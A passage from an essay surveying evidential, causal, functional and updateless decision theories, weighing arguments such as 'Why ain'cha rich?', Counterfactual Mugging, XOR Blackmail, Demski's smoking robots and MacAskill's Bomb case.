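FDT does best if we use the first two columns, which is roughly its defenders' case for it. But the experiment isn't neutral. Random assignment tests what a theory *causes*, and a follower of EDT may ask why she should care about that instead of what her act indicates. A causal decision theorist will say that only the last column gives everyone the same opportunities.

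Schwarz thinks the dispute is about what makes two choices the same. Ahmed counts choices as the same if the agents have the same information, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz counts them as the same only if everything outside the agents' control is the same, including the contents of the box, and by that standard two-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT group choices more broadly than either. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, they compare a person who can see a million with a person who can see that there isn't one. FDT still recommends taking one box, and its followers usually find the million, while followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes and usually get a thousand. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own grouping without begging the question, but he thinks the others can't justify theirs either.

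### When evidentialists are poorer

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could ask one-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" and concluded with regret that there was none. Later writers have proposed several.

Frank Arntzenius imagines repeated bets on baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she is going to win it. If she will win, she would rather win 2 than 1, and if she will lose, she would rather lose 1 than 2. So EDT always recommends the Red Sox. CDT recommends the Yankees, because her bet can't affect the game. The average results per game are

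Yankees: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

Red Sox: 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7

Ahmed replies that a loss is foreseeable only if the agent can predict it from the evidence she has when she bets. Once the predictor has told her that she will win, she can foresee that betting on the Red Sox will win her more. Schwarz accepts the calculation but asks why we should judge a theory by expected payoffs of this kind, since they are what EDT maximises.

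In the case Wells proposes, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, and can either take it for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. Paying seems absurd. But a predictor has also set a light, using these rules:

- She turned it on if the box contains the cheque and she predicted that the agent would take it for nothing.
- She turned it off if the box contains the bill and she predicted that the agent would pay.
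- Otherwise she tossed another coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. Suppose the predictor is perfect. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign that it contains the cheque, so EDT values paying at 3,000. Taking the box for nothing leaves a one in three chance of the bill, so EDT values it at about 2,667. If the light is off, the values are about −3,667 for paying and −4,000 for taking the box for nothing. An EDT agent who looks will therefore pay for the box either way. Before she looks, she foresees this and would much rather take the box for nothing, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for nothing and gains $1,000 on average. Since the coin gives both agents the cheque equally often, Wells concludes that EDT itself makes the EDT agent poor.

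Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's reply that the comparison is unfair because the agents start with different evidence. One knows she will later follow EDT, and the other knows she will later follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer can expect a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so if this difference makes the comparison unfair, the original taunt is unfair too.

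Weatherson adds a game in which the agents' evidence does not differ in this way. A player sees a coin land and announces "up" or "down". A demon then guesses how the coin landed, having already predicted what the player would say after heads and after tails. After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, the player's average payoffs are as follows:

| After tails | Demon predicted "up" | Demon predicted "down" |
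|---|---|---|
| Say "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "down" | 22 | 44 |

With a reliable demon, EDT recommends "down", which it values at 44, over "up", which it values at 34. Gallow's version of CDT in effect adds up each row, giving 74 for "up" and 66 for "down", and recommends "up". But a player who says "down" after tails reveals the coin to the demon, and gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A player who always says "up" reveals nothing, so the demon has to guess. The demon is sometimes wrong after heads, which pays the player 400 and raises the average to 127.

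If the prize for that mistake were 50 instead of 400, the player who always says "up" would average only 39.5, and EDT would do better. But the prize is available only after heads, when both theories recommend the same thing. So which theory wins more money can depend on a prize that doesn't affect the choice they disagree about. Weatherson concludes only that EDT's defenders can't coherently use the taunt, not that EDT is false. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can use it.

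### Fair problems

For any decision theory, someone can invent a problem in which its followers do badly. For example, a mind reader could give a million dollars to everyone who follows EDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. The mind reader's game is unfair because he pays people for how they reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor considers only whether someone will take one box, whatever their reasons.

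This answers the comparison with eye colour if the predictor responds to the choice itself. If she instead scans brains for a property that is only correlated with one-boxing, the problem seems no fairer than Wells's, and FDT recommends the same choice as CDT.

The Smoking Lesion itself conflicts with the requirement of accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Demski, argue that an EDT agent living among other EDT agents would be wrong to believe the usual statistics. They call the problem "badly confused" and discuss it only because of its history. So by their standard, the extra 1,000 that FDT wins in our experiment is not good evidence against EDT. The participants who abstained did so because they believed statistics that no longer applied to them.

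They also acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness. Suppose someone owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. The game depends only on what people do, but it is rigged against FDT. A fairer test could compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who has to avoid acting like a copy of a CDT agent, but nobody has a general method for finding such a counterpart.

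Schwarz refereed an earlier version of a paper defending FDT for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks what it means to say that the outcome of a fair problem for an agent "depends only on how she behaves". If this means evidential dependence, EDT will often win more than FDT on fair problems. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. There may be a reading on which FDT usually wins more, but he thinks it would have to be designed for FDT.

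Even when everyone agrees about the facts, FDT's success depends on whom we count. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays her $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000, and the blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT recommend paying, so their followers get blackmailed and lose 1,000 each. FDT recommends refusing. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, followers of FDT lose

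0.0009 × 1,000,000 = 900

on average, which is slightly better. But if we count only people who are holding a blackmail letter, followers of CDT lose 1,000 and followers of FDT lose 1,000,000. Schwarz thinks a theory should do well in the situations people actually face, however those situations came about. He says that he can't prove this to someone who prefers the other count.

He also offers a case in which FDT seems to do badly even though nobody is trying to punish its followers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a happy life without children at 100, a miserable life with them at 50, and never existing at 0, and there is a 60% chance that he would never have been born if FDT had recommended against having children. Under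 FDT, not having children then has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 and having them has a value of 50, so FDT recommends having them. A man in the same position who followed CDT would have no children and get 100.

A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* replies that agents who win do have children in this case. That may be right if whole families follow the same theory. Families that follow CDT would tend to die out, so few of their members would exist to enjoy the better life. But if we assign theories to people already alive, followers of CDT do better by 50. The result again depends on whether we assign the theory before or after the event that matters.

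Finally, Schwarz doubts that someone who wanted to build a successful agent would choose FDT. The builder could instead make a CDT agent that cares about others. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if each copy valued the other's money as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 1,000,000 and taking the thousand only 1,000, whatever the other copy did. A proud agent who would rather be ruined than give in also makes a poor target for blackmail. These examples show that we don't need FDT to get these results, but they don't answer the original question of what a selfish agent should do.

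### Whether "performs best" is a neutral standard

Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, in *Winning isn't enough*, object more generally to choosing a decision theory because it "wins". They consider several meanings of "winning" and argue that each is either barely informative or relies on principles that we would have to defend separately.

A theory's past success is a reason to prefer it only if whatever produced that success is still at work, and we need some reason to think it is. Pointing out that similar inferences have succeeded before only raises the same question about those inferences. We might instead look for a method whose results approach the best possible as it gathers more data. That would help someone who could try each method many times, but not someone who faces an important choice once and can't recover from a mistake.

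People may also say a theory "wins" when they mean only that it gives the answer they wanted. Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of someone who favours CDT over EDT because of a strong intuition that refusing to pay a certain blackmailer "wins". Such a person is again testing theories by their verdicts on cases.

To find out which of our three theories performs best, we have to ask how well people would do if they followed each one. We might take the average result among people who do follow it, the result of causing someone to follow it, or the result supposing its recommendations had been different. EDT, CDT and FDT respectively use these methods to evaluate acts, and here we would be using them to evaluate theories. The methods can give different answers, so we can't choose the theory that performs best until we have chosen a method. Schwarz similarly thinks the taunt always begs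 the question.

Winnings can still count as evidence. A theory that did worse than its rivals by all of these methods would be hard to defend, but none of the three theories is in that position.

### Dominance and Betting on the Past

Lewis and other two-boxers could argue from dominance that taking both boxes gets the agent a thousand more, whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument restates CDT without independently supporting it. Like CDT, it changes the act while holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause. If we instead hold fixed how the prediction depends on the agent's procedure, changing her choice from one box to two makes her poorer. And if we use conditional probabilities, abstaining is better than smoking in the Smoking Lesion. They conclude that dominance can't decide between the theories, because each has its own version of it.

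In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed describes a case in which following CDT's version of dominance seems plainly foolish. In *Betting on the Past*, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She must accept one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
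|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

The agent can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is better by 9 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses 1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins 1. CDT recommends Bet 1 even though she knows beforehand that she would lose it and would win Bet 2.

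EDT recommends Bet 2 because it compares a payoff of 1 from Bet 2 with −1 from Bet 1. FDT presumably recommends Bet 2 as well, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent who supposes that her procedure has a different output should otherwise respect the laws of nature. So if she supposes that the procedure leads her to take Bet 2, she must also suppose that the past caused her to take it.

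A causal decision theorist could reply that the agent has done as well as she could. When she takes Bet 1 and loses 1, P is false, so Bet 2 would have lost her 10. This is the usual defence of two-boxing, but it is less convincing here. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might have made a mistake, so an agent could take both boxes and find the million. Here, the laws rule out taking Bet 2 when P is false, which is the only way to lose the 10 that the agent is supposed to have avoided losing.

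Someone who accepts this could revise CDT to ignore impossible combinations. That leaves only −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so the revised theory recommends Bet 2. But the revision lets her act affect which past she considers, so she needs to explain why she isn't allowed to do the same in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't be wrong.

Another defence of CDT is that the agent has no real choice, since the past has already settled what she will do. On that view, nobody in a deterministic world would ever have a real choice, and CDT would have no advice for anyone there. Schwarz, who calls Ahmed's argument a powerful challenge to CDT, addresses it to someone who thinks that questions about what to do make sense even in such a world.

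### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Betting on the Past needs an agent who is certain of determinism. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe an easier way to take money from people who follow CDT. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she thought the buyer would *not* buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75 whatever the buyer does.

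The seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer's probabilities that each box contains money must add up to at least 1. At least one of them must therefore be 0.5 or more. For CDT, buying that box is worth at least

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5

and CDT recommends a purchase. But whichever box she buys, the seller has probably foreseen it. Her average result is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

and the seller can expect to make 25 cents from every such buyer. EDT recommends keeping the dollar, and so does FDT if the seller predicts by working out how the buyer will reason.

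It doesn't help the buyer to think for longer and let her opinions about the boxes settle, as Joyce recommends in the case of Murder Lesion. Whatever opinions she settles on, buying one of the boxes will look better to her than leaving. It would help if she could toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict, because she would then find money at least half the time and make a profit. So the seller needs a buyer who can't randomise, or whose coin tosses the seller can also predict.

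It is harder for the buyer to insist, as two-boxers do, that losing money is not a sign of irrationality. Schwarz suggests that two-boxing rests on the principle that you should not do something if you know that a particular alternative would leave you better off. If the seller is never wrong, then once the buyer has decided on a box, she knows that it is empty and that she would be a dollar better off if she kept her money. Buying it therefore violates the principle that was supposed to support CDT. In Betting on the Past, CDT's recommendation at least satisfies the principle, because Bet 2 would have been worse on CDT's way of supposing alternatives.

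Schwarz mentions Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper among those suggesting that CDT gives bad advice about sequences of decisions. In a longer version of their case, the buyer can pay a small sum in advance to stop the seller from making the offer, and CDT recommends paying it. She could have kept all her money by simply refusing both boxes. (This raises questions about consistency over time as well as about exploitation.)

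EDT agents can be exploited too, as we saw when they paid not to learn what was in Newcomb's opaque box. According to Wells, an EDT agent facing a 90% accurate predictor would pay up to $799,000 for this. But if she pays less than that, she still ends up richer on average than a CDT agent who looks in the box for free. So being easy to exploit is a different defect from ending up poor, and we can't use one to measure the other.

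### Whether a theory always gives a verdict

A theory has to give advice before we can ask whether the advice is good. All three theories have trouble giving any in certain cases.

EDT's trouble comes from acts the agent is certain she won't perform, such as taking the $100 bill in the earlier example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that EDT ignores such acts because it can't assign them a value. Schwarz objects that their argument needs two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, which many people, from Kolmogorov to Alan Hájek, have denied. The second is that if an act's value is undefined, every other act counts as better, and it is unclear why that should be so.

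This answers the claim that EDT forces such an agent to do what she expects. But we still need to know what the missing probabilities are. Suppose a woman is certain that she will abstain and gives the lesion a probability of 0.5. Abstaining is worth −500,000. If q is her probability for the lesion on the supposition that she smokes, then

V(smoke) = −9,000 − 980,000 × q

and EDT recommends smoking only if q is below about 0.501. The rest of her beliefs may not determine q. If she sets it at 0.5, because her reasoning tells her nothing about her arteries, she should smoke. If she sets it at 0.8, because most smokers have the lesion, she should abstain. Both numbers are coherent, so she needs some further reason for choosing between them. Demski's assumption that agents sometimes act at random supplies a number, but it depends on how the random acts come about.

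CDT's advice can change as the agent makes up her mind, as it did for Paul and his button. In a well-known story, Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow, having already predicted whether the man will be in Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to choose the other. An FDT agent accepts that Death will find him in either city, and doesn't waste money on the journey. A CDT agent could remain undecided, as Paul could. But Schwarz acknowledges that some problems have neither a stable act nor a stable state of indecision, and says he isn't sure what to recommend in them.

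CDT also has trouble when there is more than one stable option. In Weatherson's game after tails, each announcement is better if the demon has predicted it. Weatherson sorts the advice that different causal decision theorists would give into four groups:

| Theorists | Advice after tails |
|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | Say "down", as EDT recommends |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | Say "up" |
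| Spencer, Fusco | Either is permissible |
| Joyce | It depends on what the player thought she would do at the start |

Weatherson concludes that "CDT" names a family of theories. Each may give definite advice, so this is not a fatal objection to any of them, but it does mean that we can't test them all with a single case. Their disagreements don't matter in the Smoking Lesion, because smoking is better whether or not the agent has the lesion, and Weatherson defines CDT partly by its requirement that agents take such options.

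FDT's problem is more basic, because it relies on impossible suppositions in ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. Schwarz points out that mathematicians often reason from false suppositions, but they do it to derive contradictions. If FDT's recommendation is a mathematical fact, everything follows from supposing it to be different. We could then conclude both that the box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million.

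We could avoid this by letting only some consequences follow. But then the agent may be certain of basic arithmetic and also of something that arithmetic rules out. Her degrees of belief would no longer obey the laws of probability, and we would need a new way to calculate expected values from them. She would also need to know what else to change when she supposes that FDT recommends smoking, including whether it still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If that recommendation could change too, FDT could recommend smoking because of how doing so would affect an unrelated decision about boxes.

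Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these questions by starting from a given graph. They also think CDT requires impossible suppositions, since the agent must imagine acting differently while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, because a CDT agent who considers taking one box can imagine that her decision function outputs "one box", which she needn't regard as impossible.

The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that no one could draw the graph that FDT needs. A predictor will rarely run exactly the same procedure as the agent, and there may be no fact about what a slightly different procedure would have done if the agent's had given an answer it could not give. It is also unclear when two procedures are the same. The essay repeats an example from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, in which a foreign calculator puts a minus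 sign in front of its answer whenever ours would leave it out. The two calculators are computing the same thing if people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, and different things if the sign means "minus", but nothing inside the machines seems to determine which is right.

The essay then considers a natural way to make FDT precise, in which the agent asks what she would expect if she *learned* that her procedure recommends an act. This gives definite answers, but it makes FDT a version of EDT. If she learned that her procedure recommends smoking, she might well expect to have the lesion, and she would abstain. To prevent this, a defender of FDT could count only what the agent would learn about other procedures, since a lesion isn't a procedure. But suppose a small program inside the body checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, causes cancer and encourages smoking. The program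 is a procedure, and its output is correlated with her procedure's. Under the modified rule, she would abstain, although the program depends on her reasoning no more than the lesion did.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask the agent to suppose only that she is the kind of person who smokes in this situation. That supposition is possible, so it avoids the problems with supposing something mathematically impossible. But she would still have to decide whether a person of that kind has the lesion, which is the question that originally divided EDT and CDT.

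## How updateless theories fare by these tests

Followers of FDT did slightly better against the blackmailer than followers of CDT when we counted everyone, but far worse when we counted only people who received a letter. An updateless theory always counts everyone, because it ranks policies from the agent's initial standpoint, before she knows whether a letter will come.

### What an updateless agent maximises

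Let π be a policy, w a complete way the world might turn out, and P the agent's initial probabilities. We can then evaluate policies in the same two ways in which EDT and CDT evaluate acts:

Updateless EDT: V(π) = Σ P(w | π) × u(w)

Updateless CDT: U(π) = Σ P(w | do(π)) × u(w)

The agent adopts the policy with the highest total and, when she observes x, does whatever that policy assigns to x. She never replaces P with the probabilities she would have after observing x. (FDT works in much the same way, because its formula mentions x only as an input to the decision function and doesn't condition on it.)

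She still takes account of what she sees. Wei Dai gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that introduced the idea. A program has to state the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn is red, and it scores more for accurate forecasts. The urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to state the proportion of remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball is drawn, the program should answer 4/9. An agent who updated her beliefs in the ordinary way would give the same answer.

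The two methods agree here because each forecast affects only its own score. In such cases the value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and the agent can maximise each term separately. The methods can disagree when what happens after one observation depends on what she would have done after another, which usually requires someone who predicts her actions.

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski defines updateless CDT as having a CDT agent choose a policy as soon as she is born, and updateless EDT as having an EDT agent do the same. In Newcomb's problem, both theories recommend taking one box if the predictor studies the agent after she has adopted her policy, because the policy then both causes the prediction and is evidence of it. The theories disagree if something before her birth is correlated with her policy. This happens with the malicious predictor, who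 decided before she was born whether to give her the lesion. Her policy can't influence his decision, so updateless CDT recommends smoking. But a policy of abstaining is evidence that he foresaw it and didn't give her the lesion, so updateless EDT recommends abstaining.

Dai's original proposal is neither of these. His agent is an algorithm, and it treats the world as a program, or a range of possible programs, that may run the algorithm at several points. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of returning output Y on receiving input X as

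EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where E is a complete history of how the programs run and U(E) is its value. M is a "mathematical intuition", which supplies the probability of each history if the algorithm were to return Y. It is meant to capture what follows logically from that output, including what happens wherever a predictor works out the same answer. Under this proposal the agent abstains when she faces the malicious predictor, and smokes in the original case because an ordinary lesion doesn't run her algorithm. But Dai assumed the mathematical intuition without saying how it works, so his proposal has the same gap as FDT.

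He later changed the formula so that the algorithm picks a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. Suppose two copies of the algorithm receive the inputs "1" and "2", and both win a prize if they press different buttons. If each copy considers only its own input, as in the original formula, neither button looks better than the other. An algorithm that picks a whole mapping can choose "left on 1, right on 2", which wins the prize.

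### Consistency over time

A theory is *consistent over time* if it never recommends a plan in advance and then recommends abandoning it, even though the agent's values haven't changed and nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which CDT and EDT both fail this test. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. For a perfect predictor, the policies have these values in advance:

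value of paying = 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

value of refusing = 0

Now suppose the coin has landed tails. Paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because the agent knows how the coin landed and nothing she does can cause or indicate that she will get the prize. Yet *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the reference guide of the online forum LessWrong, points out that both theories would have recommended agreeing to the arrangement if someone had offered it before the toss. A CDT agent would have spent up to $4,950 on a device that forced her to pay if the coin landed tails.

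An updateless agent pays without any such device. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that her decision affects what happens after both heads and tails, and that she gives the two equal weight even after learning that the coin landed tails. Even if the predictor is imperfect, paying is the better policy as long as it raises her chance of getting the prize after heads by more than 0.01.

Nesov makes the case as unfavourable to paying as he can. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not have promised anything. The coin is deterministic, so it was never going to land heads, and she will never meet the predictor again. He asks whether giving up $100 for a purely "counterfactual benefit" can count as winning.

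One argument for disregarding the result of the coin toss uses a symmetrical game. The predictor asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands, and pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one who always refuses gets nothing, so refusing looks foolish. But ordinary EDT also recommends paying, even though it takes the result of the toss into account, because the two sides of the game are so alike that paying after heads is excellent evidence that she would have paid after tails. The game therefore doesn't show that we should disregard the coin. It is closer to a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma in which the twin exists only in the outcome that didn't happen.

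It is also unclear how much credit an updateless theory should get for being consistent over time. It passes the test by construction, since an agent who follows it makes all her choices at once. Someone who turned down every request for money would be just as consistent in Nesov's game, but $4,950 poorer in expectation. The test does show that CDT and EDT agents sometimes have reason to spend money on controlling their own later choices, as the EDT agent did when she paid to avoid seeing inside Newcomb's opaque box. Under updateless EDT she would have no reason to pay, because she would already have adopted the policy of taking one box whatever she saw.

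### XOR Blackmail before the letter arrives

XOR Blackmail, the case of the letter about termites, is a better test of whether EDT needs to be replaced or only made updateless. Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, because paying is a sure sign that the agent has no termites.

Suppose that the initial probability of termites is 1%. With the demand and the damage as before, we can work out what each policy costs before any letter arrives:

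| | No termites (0.99) | Termites (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | 0 | −1,000,000 | −10,000 |

A woman whose policy is to pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so she loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, while a woman whose policy is to refuse gets it only when she has termites. Their houses are equally likely to have termites, so paying costs $990 more on average. Updateless EDT therefore recommends refusing. It still uses conditional probabilities, but neither policy is evidence about the termites unless the agent also conditions on the letter.

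CDT and FDT also recommend refusing, though Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two theories differ on what would have happened if the recipient had paid. Under CDT, a woman who has received the letter and has termites must suppose that she would still have received it if she had paid, which would have made the letter false even though the predictor never makes mistakes. Under FDT, she supposes that no letter would have come. Under both theories, she would still have had termites.

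For some time, Demski regarded XOR Blackmail as the main effective argument for preferring CDT to EDT. He now thinks it gives no reason to prefer CDT, because updateless EDT also refuses to pay and he thinks we should adopt an updateless theory anyway. Updateless EDT's refusal shows that one can refuse the blackmailer without judging acts or policies by what they cause.

The same change removes some other objections to EDT. In the Torture case, John would pay to make a red light weaker evidence that his captors will torture him. Before he has seen any lights, the probability of torture is 0.5 whether his policy is to pay or not. With our earlier figures, paying whenever he sees red costs $1.09 on average and has no benefit, so updateless EDT recommends against paying. Updateless EDT also agrees with CDT in Wells's case of the cheque and the bill, because no policy is evidence of how the coin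 landed until the agent takes the light into account.

These cases still count against ordinary EDT. Someone who thinks an agent should always act on everything she knows can't use the updateless version to defend EDT, and may conclude that CDT is right. But anyone who already accepts an updateless theory needs some other case to decide whether it should be causal or evidential.

### Why the robots resist this remedy

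Demski designed his smoking robots to be such a case. He had been considering the hypothesis that whenever we seem to need causal reasoning, we could instead use EDT from a suitably ignorant standpoint. The robots are supposed to be a counterexample, because EDT makes the smoke-lovers give up a harmless pleasure, and choosing a policy in advance doesn't help them.

The remedy worked in XOR Blackmail because paying became good news only once the letter had arrived, and the agent could evaluate her policies as if it hadn't. The robots observe nothing before they choose, so a policy for them is just an act, or a probability of performing it. A robot picks its policy using its own utilities, which it can't observe. The policy of smoking is therefore evidence that the robot is a smoke-lover, just as the act was, and the calculation gives the same result.

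There is a policy that would help, which is to smoke if and only if one is a smoke-lover. An engineer who cared equally about both kinds of robot would value it at

0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45

compared with −50 if none of them smoked. But a policy can make a robot's act depend only on what the robot observes, and the robots can't observe which kind they are.

A commenter suggested letting the robots adopt programs that can consult an estimator of their utilities. Both kinds might then rewrite themselves as CDT agents, and the smoke-lovers would smoke. Demski replied that the other robots would have a reason not to. A robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does, so it thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the new program would find it to be a smoke-lover and make it smoke. By its present utilities, that would lower its expected utility by 0.5. If only smoke-lovers have a reason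 to rewrite themselves, doing so becomes a sign of being one, and they face the original problem again. The robots could instead copy their present utilities directly into the new program, but this choice would also provide evidence of what those utilities were. The commenter accepted the point.

Demski concludes that we seem to need CDT for this case, but he is tentative about what it shows in general. He hopes that someone can make precise the idea that CDT does better when an agent can't condition on everything that influences its choice, perhaps with an argument that might even persuade an EDT agent. The version with reversed payoffs makes such an argument less likely to work, because a CDT smoke-lover still misses a harmless pleasure there even if it chooses its policy at birth. So the robots show that updateless EDT can go wrong when agents don't know their own utilities, but not that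 updateless CDT is generally better for such agents.

### Guaranteed Payoffs and the Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a test that every updateless theory fails. According to his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. She doesn't need probabilities, so he thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy this principle.

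He illustrates the principle with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it, which will certainly burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that she would take the right-hand box, and so put the bomb in the left-hand one. If the predictor had expected her to take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

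CDT and EDT both recommend that she pay the $100. Let D be the loss in dollars that would be as bad for her as burning to death, and suppose that the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb. If her policy is to go left on seeing the bomb, the left box is empty unless the predictor has made a mistake, so the policy has an expected cost of D/10²⁴. If her policy is to go right, she almost always finds a bomb and pays $100. An updateless theory therefore recommends taking the box with the bomb in it unless D is above about 10²⁶. MacAskill considers this much more implausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

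One could object that nobody should be completely certain of anything. MacAskill answers that we could easily state a similar principle for people who are nearly certain, and the objection seems to miss what is troubling about the case.

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends going left. He holds that an updateless theory is optimal in a clear sense, because it gets the highest expected value according to the problem's initial probabilities. In his view, a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for getting agents into it, and we should evaluate agents by how they do under that whole procedure. The description of Bomb includes a predictor who is almost never wrong, so it also includes the far more probable outcomes in which someone with a policy of going left finds an empty box.

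MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by initial probabilities. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, tastes both kinds, and finds that she prefers hummus. He claims that by her initial probabilities she should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the initial probabilities should be used to compare policies rather than individual choices. Say she was initially 60% confident of preferring avocado, and a sandwich is worth 10 if it is the kind she prefers and 0 otherwise. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 6, but choosing whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 10. An updateless agent therefore eats the hummus.

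This deals with the sandwiches but not with Bomb. A defender of going left may compare the agent to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler can't take back her stake, whereas the agent hasn't yet touched either box and can still save her life for $100. The theory has to explain why a policy that would have been good for her in other circumstances gives her a reason not to.

Another commenter points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box, it would have gone left, so the agent can tell from the bomb that the predictor has made a mistake. The prediction then didn't depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb, so even an updateless theory tells her to go right. If the simulation also saw a bomb, she may be the simulation. An agent who cared only about her own experiences could reason that her choice hardly matters if she is the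 simulation, but that going left will kill her if she isn't, so she should go right. Dai's theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to complete histories of the world and not to an individual's place in them. The commenter thinks this could be a real limitation for human beings, who plausibly have such selfish values.

Guaranteed Payoffs also has consequences that many people reject. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the man who has reached town knows exactly what paying the driver will cost him, so the principle requires him to keep his money. People who think he should pay can't accept the principle without restriction. They might restrict it to agents who have gained nothing from their policy, like the woman facing the bomb. The hitchhiker would then be exempt, because he is alive as a result of the fact that he was going to pay. But someone in Counterfactual Mugging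 whose coin has landed tails has gained nothing either, so the restricted principle would still forbid paying, even though the plan to pay was good in advance.

No theory that approves of the arrangement in Counterfactual Mugging beforehand can pass both tests. If the coin lands tails, consistency over time requires the agent to pay, but Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse, so we can't require a sensible theory to pass both. In this case, CDT and EDT satisfy only Guaranteed Payoffs, while updateless theories satisfy only consistency over time.

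### Rational choice or commitment

MacAskill thinks part of the disagreement arises because CDT and EDT are supposed to tell us which acts are right, whereas FDT's defenders often seem to be asking which procedure an agent would do best to have. He suggests using CDT to evaluate both acts and procedures. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this *global* version of CDT may imply that defecting is the right act and also that we should become people who cooperate, for example because others can tell what we are like. These verdicts are consistent, because the best character to have may sometimes lead to an act that isn't the best one available.

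Schmied develops a similar idea in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026). He proposes that we read FDT and updateless theories as accounts of what to commit ourselves to, not of rational choice. Everyone can agree that it would be worth committing in advance to pay in Counterfactual Mugging, so we could make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed ourselves to. Someone who has made this commitment pays after tails out of something like loyalty to her past self, and needn't claim that paying is the best choice at that point. Schmied argues that this reading gives the same practical recommendations as FDT but sounds much less strange.

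On this reading, we should expect CDT and updateless theories to agree about the Smoking Lesion, as they usually do. A causal decision theorist has no reason to promise to abstain, so smoking doesn't conflict with any commitment she has made.

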